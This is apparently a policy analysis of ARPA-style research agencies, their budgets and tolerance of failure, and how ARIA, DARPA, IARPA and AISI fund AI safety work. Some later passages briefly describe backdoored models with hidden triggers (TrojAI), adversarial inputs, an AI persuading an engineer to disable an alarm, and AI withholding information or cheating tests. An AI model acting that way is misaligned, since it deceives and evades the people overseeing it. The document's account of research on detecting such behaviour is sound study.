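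If results mattered most, an agency's budget would rise after a favourable review and fall after a bad one, compared with similar agencies in the same year. Members of Congress would also defend successful projects outside their own states. The record so far gives this explanation little support, though there have been only two reviews of ARPA-E and the second is too recent to judge its effect.

If geography mattered most, members with awards in their districts should be more likely to defend the agency than other members of the same party. Researchers could check this by comparing a map of ARPA-E's awards with the names on the 2018 letter. A link would not show that the awards caused the support, because districts with large universities win more awards and may elect members who like research anyway. Changes to district boundaries would give a better test, because the same member can gain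 or lose a university with ARPA-E funding, and researchers could see whether that member's support changes too.

ARPA-E brings little money to each congressional district on average. Shared equally among the 435 House districts, its FY2026 budget would come to about $800,000 each, roughly a third of an average award. The House voted for a bill that left out ARPA-E in 2017, when its awards were already widely spread. ARIA has survived so far with about two-thirds of its awards by value in London and the neighbouring regions, so an agency can survive for a few years without spreading its awards widely.

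The size explanation predicts that an agency will attract more opposition as it grows. ARPA-E's history does not fit this well. Trump tried to abolish it while it was smaller, but after it had grown he asked only for a large cut. ARPA-H has kept a budget more than three times ARPA-E's. A small budget can also hurt an agency, because its supporters, like its opponents, may decide that it is not worth a fight. AgARDA and ARPA-I, the American copies of DARPA for agriculture and infrastructure, cost almost nothing, yet Congress did not give them enough money to start properly.

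The FY2026 cut is more informative than the four failed attempts at abolition. ARPA-E's reported results had improved, its awards were as widely spread as before and its budget was still tiny by federal standards, but Congress cut its funding along with that of several other kinds of energy research. Members seem to have treated ARPA-E much like other energy offices that were out of favour that year.

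## How tolerance of failure survives the demand for results

Congress seems to have paid little attention to results when it set ARPA-E's budget, but a politician who wants to cut an ARPA-style agency can always point to its failures. Whether public money is well spent on programmes that will mostly miss their goals depends on how many of them the agency runs and how long a government will wait for results.

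### The odds of one large success

Suppose each programme has a chance *p* of a large success, and no programme's result affects another's. The chance that *n* programmes all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Number of programmes | Chance of at least one success if *p* is 10% | If *p* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 23% |
| 7 | 52% | 30% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |
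| 20 | 88% | 64% |

In November 2024, Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, said that its seven programmes were "not enough of a portfolio" (House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) (non-inquiry session)*, 2024). A year later he thought ARIA needed at least a dozen research areas, and perhaps 20 in its first decade.

Nobody knows the value of *p*. Matt Clifford, then ARIA's chair, said he would be surprised if more than one of the seven succeeded. That fits a *p* of 10 per cent, which gives only a 15 per cent chance of two or more successes. ARIA's board wants each programme to be ambitious enough that its success would justify the whole agency if nothing else works.

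The formula is too optimistic if programmes tend to fail together, for example because Britain has too few investors to develop what they produce. Suppose conditions are equally likely to be good or bad, and each programme has a 20 per cent chance of success in good conditions and no chance in bad ones. Each programme's overall chance is still 10 per cent, but 20 programmes have only a 49 per cent chance of producing at least one success, and adding more can't raise that above 50 per cent.

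A budget cut reduces the number of projects an agency can attempt, often by a larger percentage than the cut itself. The FY2027 request, set out in the US Department of Energy's *Advanced Research Projects Agency*, would cut ARPA-E's budget by 43 per cent but its project money by 48 per cent, because the $40 million for running costs would stay the same. If each programme had an independent 10 per cent chance of a large success, and a cut of that size left an agency with ten programmes instead of 20, its chance of at least one large success would fall from 88 to 65 per cent. Losing a single programme also matters more in a small portfolio, lowering that chance by five percentage points if the agency has seven programmes, compared with about one point if it has 20.

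Even a sound portfolio may produce only failures while a particular government is in office. An agency might start two programmes at the beginning of each year, each lasting four years, and a success might take ten years from its launch to prove its worth. If a government takes office at the end of the agency's third year and serves for five years, ten programmes will have finished by the time it leaves, and about nine of them will have failed. If the tenth is a success, nobody will know for at least another two years.

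Successful research can take about a decade to prove its value. Gur gave the example of DARPA's early funding for mRNA technology, which showed promise in immunology after a few years but took about a decade to prove its value, during the Covid-19 pandemic.

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) argues that nobody can measure the rate of one-in-a-thousand ideas accurately soon enough to help politicians decide an agency's future. ARPA-E has funded about 1,700 projects. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being transformational, there would be an 18 per cent chance that none were. For an agency half as good at finding such projects, the chance would be 43 per cent. Finding none would therefore be only weak evidence that ARPA-E was the worse kind of agency.

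### How agencies make failure bearable

ARIA tries to set expectations before programmes fail. Clifford, for example, said he could accept all but one of the early programmes missing their goals, and the ARIA Act's clause on high-risk research gives this tolerance some legal support. He also warned of the temptation to look for quick wins, or to disguise failures to make the success rate look higher. But he told MPs that ARIA had no appetite for financial risk, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025). An agency that wants the public to forgive failed experiments has to keep its accounts in order, because critics will readily confuse failed experiments with financial mismanagement.

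Publishing each programme's thesis in advance also helps, because outsiders can object while there is still time to change course. Gur wanted experts to disagree about these theses, since a programme they all thought brilliant would probably be funded by someone else, and one they all thought hopeless was probably a bad idea. But a public target, such as AI hardware at a thousandth of today's cost, also makes it easy for critics to declare failure.

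The National Academies found in 2017 that among proposals with the same average score, ARPA-E's programme directors tended to choose the ones that divided the reviewers. The agency would have rejected about half of the projects it funded if it had followed the scores alone.

Once research begins, ARIA's directors review every project each quarter and rate it red, amber or green. Suraj Bramhavar, who runs the AI hardware programme, decided within six months that two of his projects were not what he had expected, and ARIA moved to close them. Gur said the agency celebrated red ratings because they showed it was learning. Stopping a weak project early also frees money for the rest of the programme.

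ARIA's programmes normally last three to five years. Gur expected an important field to need a second programme, and perhaps a third, each designed around lessons from the previous one. Even a programme that missed its goal might lead to a better version under a new director.

Allison Gardner, a Labour MP and scientist, was not reassured. She pointed out that in a radically new field, researchers may spend three years just getting their equipment to work, then have to look for more money as they start getting results. Clifford replied that researchers should not depend on a single funder. If nobody else wanted to support the work after three to five years, he said, ARIA had failed to build enough interest in it.

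That is a reasonable test for a technology that companies could sell. It disadvantages research with no obvious buyer, which other funders may neglect for the same reasons that ARIA took it up. For such research, the possibility of a second programme offers much less security than a ten-year award.

### What ARPA-E does with struggling projects

The National Academies note that ARPA-E's founding law requires its programme directors to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations. But of the 440 completed projects in the 2017 review, ARPA-E had ended only 25 early, or about 6 per cent.

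The directors rate projects every quarter, much as ARIA's do. Green means that a project is on track, yellow that it has missed milestones but can recover, and red that it has missed major milestones and may not recover. Across the review, 55 per cent of ratings were green, 38 per cent yellow and 7 per cent red. A red project had a 34 per cent chance of a better rating in the next quarter, though this probably overstates the weakest projects' chances, since a closed project would get no further rating. Some projects recovered after several red quarters in a row, so a rule that automatically closed such projects would have ended useful work.

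Directors changed projects much more often than they closed them. At least 45 per cent of projects had a milestone added or removed, and the average project gained half a year and $200,000. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found that directors made such changes more in response to poor performance than to strong. This suggests that directors used their freedom mainly to limit losses rather than to put more money behind the best projects.

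Ending projects early saves fairly little money. ARPA-E's average award was $2.3 million, so stopping all 25 projects halfway through would have saved about $29 million, or 3 per cent of what the 440 projects cost. The threat of closure may matter more than the savings, because it gives a research team a reason to face problems early.

Goldstein and Kearney also found that projects with a shortened timetable or a reduced budget were less likely to produce short-term results than other projects that ended up about the same size. The directors may have correctly identified the weaker teams, or the cuts may have disrupted research that would otherwise have produced results.

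Sixty-one per cent of projects never received a red quarterly rating, a surprisingly high share for an agency that takes large risks. One explanation is that a project can meet every technical milestone and still fail to change the energy industry. Another is that directors relax milestones when a team struggles, which would hide some failures. The National Academies could not settle this, because ARPA-E did not systematically record why milestones changed.

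About 70 per cent of projects changed programme director at least once, but this made no measurable difference to whether they ended early or finished with a good rating. New directors seem able to look after the projects they inherit, though these figures do not show whether they would fund the same team's next project.

Close supervision may still make high-impact research less likely. Azoulay and colleagues cite earlier research on scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US charity that lets them choose and change their own direction. These scientists published more high-impact papers than similar scientists whose government grants had fixed aims. ARPA agencies take some of this freedom from researchers and give it to programme directors, who explore by choosing new fields. The model therefore depends heavily on hiring directors who want to take risks.

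### Signs of growing caution

According to Lowry, the 2026 National Academies review found that ARPA-E's hiring had shifted since its early years towards people late in their careers and people from national laboratories, and away from those who had worked only in industry. Most programme directors had never had a role at a start-up. The committee recommended that ARPA-E hire from a wider range of backgrounds and career stages, and measure performance in ways that reward risk.

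Older directors are not necessarily more cautious. Someone near the end of a successful career may worry less about a public failure than a 35-year-old who needs another job in three years. "Building a Culture of Risk-Taking," in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that fixed terms attract people willing to take risks. But a director who expects to return to a national laboratory may hesitate to fund work that threatens its existing research. About three-quarters of ARIA's first directors were mainly academics, and it deliberately recruited more people from industry for the second group.

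The growth of SCALEUP, ARPA-E's scheme for earlier award winners, may be another sign of caution. The agency invited applications in 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2024, and the latest competition accepts them on a rolling basis. These projects have already overcome the main research problems, so they are safer than first-time projects and more likely to produce visible results to show politicians.

They also meet a need, because few other funders support energy companies at this stage. But SCALEUP could crowd out new ideas as the budget falls. At about $40 million a year, it takes roughly 13 per cent of ARPA-E's project money for FY2026, but would take 25 per cent under the FY2027 request. The National Academies want Congress to triple SCALEUP and add the money to the agency's budget. If Congress tripled it without adding the money, that share would rise to 75 per cent.

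Under that request, the US Department of Energy plans no more than two new focused programmes, along with SCALEUP and an open competition for ideas in any area of energy. In 2018, ARPA-E's roughly 15 programme directors each typically created one programme in a three-year term, or about five a year in total. The department also wants new work to support "energy dominance", especially through reliable, constant sources of power. This policy narrows the subjects ARPA-E can fund more than it limits risky research, since a new kind of fusion reactor would fit the policy and could easily fail. The open competition, which ARPA-E has run every three years since 2009, also leaves some room for ideas outside the policy.

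Worries that ARPA-E is too cautious are at least ten years old. OurEnergyPolicy's *Can Additional Funding Boost ARPA-E's Tolerance for Risk?* (2016) describes concern that the agency was under pressure to produce quick results and had funded only 2 per cent of applications in 2015. A low acceptance rate is weak evidence of caution by itself, because an agency that funds one application in 50 could still choose the riskiest.

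DARPA's history suggests that an agency can become more cautious and then recover. DARPA relied on broad aims and talented people in the 1960s and 1990s, but put more weight on milestones under its director from 1975 to 1977 and under Tony Tether from 2001 to 2008. During Tether's term, the share of DARPA's money going to university researchers fell by half while its total budget stayed about the same. These swings depended partly on who led the agency, so the next director may be able to reverse a drift towards caution. However, a change of director after 2008 would have done little for a university group that lost its funding in 2003.

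### ARIA's climate-cooling programme

The public can turn against an agency over the subject of its research as well as over its failures. ARIA's Exploring Climate Cooling programme studies ways to cool the planet deliberately, for example by reflecting more sunlight back into space. O'Callaghan (2026), in *'It's extremely controversial'*, explains that scientists have long avoided the subject, partly because many feared it would weaken efforts to reduce emissions.

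ARIA anticipated the trouble. In 2024 Lord Berkeley, a member of the Lords committee, asked whether the agency might have to close a project after a public backlash. Clifford called the programme ARIA's most obviously controversial so far, but did not want fear of a hypothetical backlash to limit the agency's ambition.

The programme's director had already changed its design after talking to critics. He set rules on what applicants could do, and ARIA appointed international experts to an oversight committee. They reviewed every proposal that ARIA planned to fund and could see all the information about the projects. They could not stop a project, but they could voice concerns publicly at any time without permission. Gur did not want to give them a veto because he thought it would make the committee too conservative.

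The backlash came in 2025. For example, *Cloudy with a chance of taxpayer's funds* (O'Donnell, 2025), an article in a student newspaper, said the UK was spending £60 million to "dim the sun" and would use sulphur dioxide, a toxic gas. Gur told MPs that nothing in the programme released toxic chemicals into the environment. ARIA responded by publishing the proposals, the contracts and answers to common questions. This took staff time, and Clifford said the episode was unpleasant for many staff.

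Gardner, an MP, wrongly said during the hearing that ARIA had eventually had to close a project, and ARIA added a correction to the transcript saying it had closed none. The programme was still running in November 2026, with a budget of £56.8 million, according to ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026). Some of that money pays for research on who should decide whether any country uses these technologies.

So a controversial programme can survive, at least when ministers defend it, as the science secretary did here. A less friendly minister could have used the conditions on ARIA's grant to stop it. The episode may also have made other programme directors more reluctant to choose contentious subjects, and that effect would not show up in a count of cancelled projects.

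Controversy still looks more dangerous than technical failure. Bramhavar's two projects ended without a political row because a programme director made the decision and ARIA had always expected some projects to fail. Congress closed DARPA's Total Information Awareness over privacy concerns, and the US health department cited its priorities, not missed milestones, when it cancelled ARPA-H programmes. But ARIA has not yet had to defend a large programme that spent all its money and missed its goal, so its tolerance of technical failure has been tested only mildly.

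### Whether early results are a fair price for public money

A minister could accept all these arguments and still reasonably ask for something to show for the money. Without any early results, a badly run agency could spend a decade excusing its failures as the kind it is meant to tolerate. Its programme directors would have left by then, and Azoulay and colleagues point out that a failed programme does not necessarily harm a director's next career move.

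Repeated failure should eventually count against an agency. Suppose a minister thinks it equally likely that an agency is sound, with a 10 per cent chance of success in each programme, or useless, with no chance. After one failed programme, the minister should put the probability that the agency is sound at 47 per cent. This should fall to 32 per cent after seven failures and 11 per cent after 20. Closing the agency after one failure would be foolish, but after 20 the minister would have good reason to ask hard questions.

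An agency asked for early successes can supply them by choosing easier work. Suppose a safe programme has a 60 per cent chance of producing something worth £60 million, while a risky one has a 10 per cent chance of producing something worth £2 billion. Ten safe programmes are almost certain to yield at least one success, and are worth £360 million on average. Ten risky ones are worth £2 billion on average but have a 35 per cent chance of yielding nothing. If the programmes cost the same, the public should prefer the risky ones, but a minister facing an election might prefer the safe ones.

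However, risky research does not always do worse in the short term. In Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, Anna Goldstein argues that critics simply assume it does, and that researchers should compare ARPA-E's start-ups with those from less risky programmes. The agency's good patent record gives her some support, though producing patents is far from changing the energy system.

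Governments could ask for early evidence that does not depend on a finished product. Gur looked for new technical abilities, researchers moving into a field and investors following them. He counted about seven start-ups from ARIA's work by September 2025. In 2010 ARPA-E started a programme on storing electricity for the grid and required applicants to aim for a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. According to Azoulay and colleagues, that figure became a common benchmark for the industry, which was useful whether or not a particular battery worked.

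The 2026 National Academies committee also wanted ARPA-E to publish more of what it learned from projects that missed their milestones. An agency that did this could show a new government why an approach had failed and which researchers had changed their plans as a result. It might have much less to report from a project that met a series of easy milestones.

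## What AI safety research these agencies fund, and for how long

ARPA-E and ARPA-H fund AI mainly as a tool for energy and medicine. ARIA funds AI safety directly through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme scheduled to run from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Less than halfway through, ARIA cancelled the largest award it had planned and began to change the purpose of the rest of the programme.

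### What Safeguarded AI set out to do

Engineers usually test an AI system on many examples, but this cannot rule out failures in cases nobody tried. David Dalrymple, the software engineer who designed Safeguarded AI, wanted mathematical guarantees instead.

Suppose an AI system controls part of an electricity grid. Experts first write a "world model", a mathematical description of how the grid behaves, including how demand may change and how often power lines fail. They also write a safety specification, such as the highest acceptable chance of a blackout. The AI then proposes a plan for running the grid and a proof that the plan meets the specification in the world model. A small, trusted program checks the proof. If the proof fails, a simpler backup controller runs the grid.

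Checking a proof can be much easier than finding one, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. One of the theory projects in ARIA's *Funded projects*, at the University of Birmingham, studies a kind of proof that shows why. The AI looks for a formula *V* that gives every possible state of the grid a number, never below zero. *V* must be at least 1 in any state that counts as a blackout, and its expected value must never rise from one moment to the next. If both conditions hold, a standard theorem gives:

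chance of ever having a blackout ≤ *V*(starting state)

If *V* is 0.0001 at the start, the chance of a blackout is at most one in 10,000, however long the grid runs. Finding *V* may take a lot of computing, but the checker only has to confirm the two conditions.

The guarantee holds only as far as the world model is accurate. If the model leaves out a way for the AI to cause harm, such as persuading an engineer to switch off an alarm, the proof does not rule out that harm. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann accepts that safety will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check carefully.

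Dalrymple also hoped that if AI proved useful in industry under these guarantees, governments and companies would agree to release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checked its actions in this way.

### The original plan

The programme began with three parts: tools, machine learning and applications. Work on the tools started with mathematical theory. ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for this theory in the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards, according to *Safeguarded AI*, a funding notice from Innovate UK KTN, a government-backed business network. ARIA eventually funded 22 theory projects.

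Another £14.2 million was for software to store and check the proofs, and for ways to help people work with it. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists those projects as lasting 27 or 30 months, with a decision after the first year on whether to continue. ARIA also offered £3.4 million for economists, lawyers and social scientists to study questions such as who should set the acceptable level of risk, and chose six teams.

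The machine-learning part was a single award of £18 million. A non-profit organisation with strong governance and security would use it to develop AI that could do the modelling and proving. ARIA planned to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals for the award.

Nine teams across the UK tried the approach on practical problems, and Oxford researchers led two of the teams (University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025)). Another team, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

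### What ARIA dropped and added

ARIA stopped the £18 million competition in late 2025, shortly before applications closed, and moved the money to the tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had told colleagues he would probably choose no winner, because he now expected general-purpose AI models to gain the necessary abilities anyway. Antony Rowstron, then ARIA's chief technology officer, suggested stopping the competition immediately, and Ilan Gur, then its chief executive, agreed.

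ARIA's decision not to make the award was a quick and fairly sensible use of the freedom that ARPA-style agencies give their staff. A conventional funder might have gone ahead because it had advertised the award. But the original plan would have given an important capability to a non-profit that ARIA had vetted, and the programme now relies more on models from commercial AI companies. Dalrymple also wants those companies to train new models with ARIA's free tools. He argues that a proof checker is harder for an AI to cheat than an ordinary software test. The training could also make the models more capable in general, which some safety researchers would consider a drawback.

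ARIA then dropped its planned second round of applications in areas such as energy and transport. It let the first nine teams finish on schedule and said it might extend a few of them. The new applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight projects, together worth £22 million, that use AI to help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA is accepting further proposals, for awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team.

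ARIA still advertises a budget of £59 million for the programme, but the sums it has announced for theory, software, social research and cybersecurity, plus the £18 million it moved, come to £61.1 million. That total excludes the nine application teams and any theory funding after the first year. ARIA has presumably spent less than it first offered on some parts, or added money without changing the advertised budget.

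Dalrymple also stepped down as programme director after almost three years and became a technical adviser. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as an ordinary result of its three-year terms, which ARIA can extend by two years. Existing contracts for the tools did not change.

Between June and September 2026, ARIA moved Safeguarded AI from a research area called "Mathematics for Safe AI" to a broader one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

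### AI progress or politics

ARIA attributes most of these changes to AI progress. AI models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected when he designed the programme, so paying a separate team to develop similar abilities looked like poor value. Better models also made cyberattacks easier, which made secure software more urgent.

The programme gave up its hope of a worldwide gatekeeper partly for political reasons. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on one has become less likely, and that the programme will focus on making society more resilient instead. ARIA had also assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and says this proved wrong. A gatekeeper offers little protection against an attacker who can use a powerful model without it.

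These were judgements about governments and companies around the world, and there is no public sign that a British minister asked for the changes. ARIA's own staff cancelled the £18 million award months before Andy Burnham's government took office.

The new direction suits the British government, which renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. ARIA signed a collaboration agreement with the institute that July. Cybersecurity also suits ARIA's new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who is known for her work on verified software at DARPA. But Dalrymple was already proposing a mathematically verified firewall for power grids and water systems in November 2025, before she started. She may have encouraged the shift, but AI progress is enough to explain it.

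This leaves AI safety researchers with a narrower programme. Secure software can limit the damage from a hostile or badly behaved AI system, but it does not show whether the system has dangerous goals. Ammann treats that question as open and outside the programme's control, and plans to keep watching whether the leading models "remain reasonably steerable through 2030".

### Scaling Trust

ARIA's other large programme in this area, Scaling Trust, has £49.8 million to help AI agents deal securely with one another on behalf of their users. For example, two agents might agree the price of a house without revealing their users' price limits. The agents will compete in an online "Arena", which scores them on completing tasks and following their security rules. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) sets aside £8 million for prizes, and a separate contract to build the Arena is worth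 up to £10 million over three years.

The first research grants are for £100,000 to £3 million and last three to 18 months. ARIA planned to sign them by 12 June 2026, so the longest should end around December 2027. It will decide in mid-2027 which teams to give more money.

ARIA wanted three of these grants to create long-term research centres for their fields, although each would start with at most 18 months of funding. It also hoped to fund at least four smaller theory teams. By October 2026, ARIA listed seven teams building tools, including a new centre led from Cambridge, but said it was starting the theory work with only two teams. The call is still open, so more can join later.

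Safety researchers may struggle to find a suitable programme at ARIA. *Scaling Trust* (2026), ARIA's set of answers for applicants, says "this is not an AI safety programme" and warns that proposals too focused on safety will be at a disadvantage. It advises those applicants to look at Safeguarded AI. A few months later, Safeguarded AI opened a new call limited to cybersecurity. Neither programme's main call would now suit a mathematician who wants to study how AI systems acquire their goals.

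### The exploratory grants

That mathematician's best chance at ARIA may be one of its exploratory grants, called "opportunity seeds". ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 of these, each worth up to £500,000. Together they cost at most £7.5 million, and probably less, because ARIA expected most grants to be below the £500,000 limit, according to its *‘Mathematics for Safe AI’ funding call*.

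The 15 projects are closer to mainstream AI safety than much of the main programme now is. One studies ways to extract information that an AI system has but leaves out of its answers. Another, at the research group Timaeus, applies a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn. All were active in June 2026, but ARIA has not published their end dates.

ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* describes the next group of grants, which fund 11 new projects on checking physical objects and living things, for example with markers deep inside a 3D-printed part that prove where it came from. The research is useful, but little of it concerns the safety of AI systems.

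In June 2026 ARIA added £3.2 million and 26 months to a contract originally worth about £177,000 with Galois, a US software company (ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026)). ARIA does not say which project the contract covers, but the original amount fits Galois's exploratory grant for testing how well AI can verify software. If the contract was still running when ARIA extended it, the work will continue until at least August 2028, eight months after Safeguarded AI is due to end.

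### Earlier programmes at DARPA and IARPA

Safeguarded AI's cybersecurity work follows **HACMS**, a DARPA programme that Fisher designed and that ran from 2012 to 2017. Its researchers wrote software for drones and other vehicles and proved mathematically that it was free of certain flaws. DARPA then hired hackers to attack the vehicles, including a helicopter that could carry a crew. The verified parts, including the operating system core seL4, withstood the attacks. Ammann notes that such proofs have usually become much harder as software grows, and she hopes AI can solve this problem.

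DARPA continued the work through two later programmes. CASE, which began in about 2018, developed tools for designing secure systems, and PROVERS, from about 2024, aims to make proofs practical for engineers without special training. In 2021 CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, stopped supporting the team behind seL4 as the agency put more emphasis on AI, even though the team's results were famous. The University of New South Wales kept the team going.

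**GARD**, another DARPA programme, ran from about 2020 to 2024 and developed defences against inputs that deceive AI, such as a sticker that makes an image-recognition system misread a road sign. The Defense Department's AI office was to take on some of the tools. In 2025 DARPA started SABER, which deals with a similar problem. It assembles specialists to attack AI systems that the military plans to use and find their weaknesses, so a university team that worked on the theory in GARD would not necessarily have a place in it.

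IARPA, the intelligence agencies' version of DARPA, ran **TrojAI** from 2019 until about 2025. Its researchers looked for hidden flaws that an attacker can plant in a model during training. A tampered model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a small mark on an image. The US standards institute, NIST, produced large sets of clean and tampered models to test the detection methods, and these sets are still available to other researchers. While TrojAI was still running, IARPA started BENGAL, a separate programme on weaknesses in language models, but it has not announced a direct successor to TrojAI.

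### How much of the work continued

The table compares these programmes. The American ones have no simple spending totals, because DARPA reports its spending year by year and IARPA's budget is classified.

| Programme or part | Duration | Money | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | £59m | No second programme announced |
| – Theory | From 2024 | Up to £3.5m in first year | At least 7 of 22 projects closed by September 2026, at least 11 still active |
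| – Machine learning | Cancelled in 2025 | £18m planned | Money moved to tools |
| – Cybersecurity | From 2026 | £22m so far | Call for more teams |
| Exploratory AI safety grants (ARIA) | End dates not published | 15 grants of up to £500,000 | One apparently extended by £3.2m |
| Scaling Trust (ARIA) | First grants from 2026, for 3 to 18 months | £49.8m | Second call planned for mid-2027 |
| HACMS (DARPA) | 2012 to 2017 | No single total | CASE, then PROVERS, both at DARPA |
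| GARD (DARPA) | About 2020 to 2024 | No single total | Defense Department AI office, and SABER at DARPA |
| TrojAI (IARPA) | 2019 to about 2025 | Classified | No direct successor announced |

Three of the five full programmes have ended, and two of those led to later programmes on related problems. DARPA paid for most of that work, and other parts of the Defense Department paid for some. Three programmes are too few to reliably estimate how often one leads to another, and all of them served the military or the intelligence agencies, which had their own reasons to want the results.

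A successor programme also helps a field more reliably than it helps a particular team, because each one holds a new competition with new aims, often under a new programme director. Galois, which worked on HACMS and now has money from ARIA, is an encouraging exception, but it is an established company with many other contracts. A group of four mathematicians at a university could not wait as easily for the next competition.

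ARIA's programmes are too young for the same test, but its treatment of individual projects gives some early evidence. It announced theory funding for only one year, and at least half of the theory projects were still active about two years later. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of AI alignment, had a theory project that had closed by September 2026, but she also held one of the exploratory grants that summer.

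Among the application teams, HASH appears to have done best. In April 2026 ARIA extended one of HASH's contracts by 18 months and raised its value from about £0.8 million to £6.5 million. ARIA did not say which programme the contract belongs to, but the extension fits its plan to keep a few of the strongest teams. The increase was about a quarter of the £22 million for all eight cybersecurity projects, so the change of direction did not hurt everyone who had worked on the old plan.

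In all these cases, the next funder was ARIA. It has not announced that an investor, a company or another public funder has taken over any of its AI safety projects. One may later take over the work on secure software, which companies have reason to buy, but this is less likely for the theory, which has no obvious customer.

ARIA may keep some of this research going itself. In mid-2026 it expected to spend £10 million on a joint call for Safeguarded AI and Scaling Trust, starting in December 2026 and lasting 48 months. This could support a few teams until late 2030, but ARIA warns that such forecasts are not commitments. The 48 months may also be the length of the call rather than of each grant. Someone will also need to maintain the free software after 2027, and Ammann has not yet settled who.

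## Whether a decade of AI safety research can depend on such an agency

A researcher who began work on a ten-year problem under Safeguarded AI in mid-2024 will still have more than six years of work left when the programme ends in 2027. ARIA can pay for those years only if it still exists, still funds AI safety and chooses to renew that line of work. The ten-year bar on dissolving ARIA makes the agency fairly safe until 2032, but ARIA could still stop funding AI safety, or any one team, before then.

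### A worked estimate

Suppose an agency faces a 3 per cent risk of abolition each year. It then has a 74 per cent chance of lasting ten years. A team funded through awards of a little over three years each would need two renewals to cover the decade.

At each renewal, suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the agency still funds AI safety and, if it does, a 70 per cent chance that it picks this line of work again. Together these give 49 per cent, or roughly an even chance. The chance of unbroken support for ten years is then:

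0.74 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.18

Some evidence supports the 3 per cent, which lies between the average risk for the US agencies in Lewis's data and the lower risk for those that Congress created by law, although he left out research institutions. The 50 per cent is a guess. DARPA's few programmes in this area are little help in choosing a better figure, because a field can get a successor programme without the same team winning a place in it. The estimate also treats the two renewals as independent, but a team that wins the first is probably better than average, which would raise its chance of winning the second.

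The table shows how the result changes with different guesses.

| Chance of each renewal | No risk of abolition | 3% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 70% | 49% | 36% | 29% |
| 90% | 81% | 60% | 48% |

The team's chances depend much more on renewal than on whether the agency is abolished. Even if the agency could never close, a 50 per cent chance at each of two renewals would give the team only a 25 per cent chance of being funded for the whole decade. Raising the chance of each renewal to 70 per cent would roughly double the team's overall chance.

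A second funder with the same odds would help. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one supported the work for the whole decade would be 1 − 0.82², or about 33 per cent.

Independence is a generous assumption, though, because two British public funders depend on the same Treasury, and one election could turn ministers against both. If political conditions made the two funders always renew or refuse together, and only their risks of abolition were separate, the chance that at least one lasts would be 0.25 × (1 − 0.26²), or about 23 per cent. The second funder would then add five percentage points instead of 15. If a single decision also determined whether both were abolished, the second funder would add nothing.

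### Other public funders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for the British government and funds outside research. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set it up in 2023, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Labour then promised it £240 million in the 2025 spending review, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The October 2026 Budget included cuts to capital spending, yet AISI gained another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) puts the wider package at about £600 million, with the biggest share going to biosecurity.

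AISI is now working under its third prime minister, to whom its directors addressed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). It has survived with less legal protection than ARIA. It is part of a government department, so ministers could probably close or merge it without a new Act.

AISI's largest grant scheme, the Alignment Project, has been less secure. It funds research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The UK government launched it in July 2025 and invited other governments, companies and philanthropists to contribute. AISI reported more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. In February 2026 the first 60 projects won grants from a fund of £27 million, £5.6 million of it from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI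 development*.

The government promised a second round, which GovConExec expected that summer. But AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says, without giving a reason, that AISI is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expects to offer other academic grants. A shortage of money is probably not the reason, since AISI's budget was growing.

The scheme had also lost some of the people behind it. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, explains in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to California for family reasons. He and two colleagues from AISI's alignment team then helped found Resolution, a non-profit that combines alignment theory with experiments. Their departure may have contributed to the decision, but nobody has confirmed this. Teams from the first round have a funder that is growing and still cares about AI safety, but they have no second round to enter.

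AISI's other grants are smaller. Its Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project and normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team reports on its milestones, according to AISI's *Grants*. A university can easily wait for the money, but a new non-profit may struggle to pay its staff in the meantime.

The American equivalent changed more abruptly. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within NIST, the national standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it more work on national security and American competitiveness. It survived, but it never funded much outside research, so it could not have supported many ten-year projects.

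Research councils, the conventional public funders, are steadier. Their awards typically last three to five years, and some last longer. UK Research and Innovation funded a doctoral centre in safe and trusted AI that opened in London in 2019 and admitted five yearly intakes of students to four-year courses. However, the councils' review panels may never approve work on an unusual theory.

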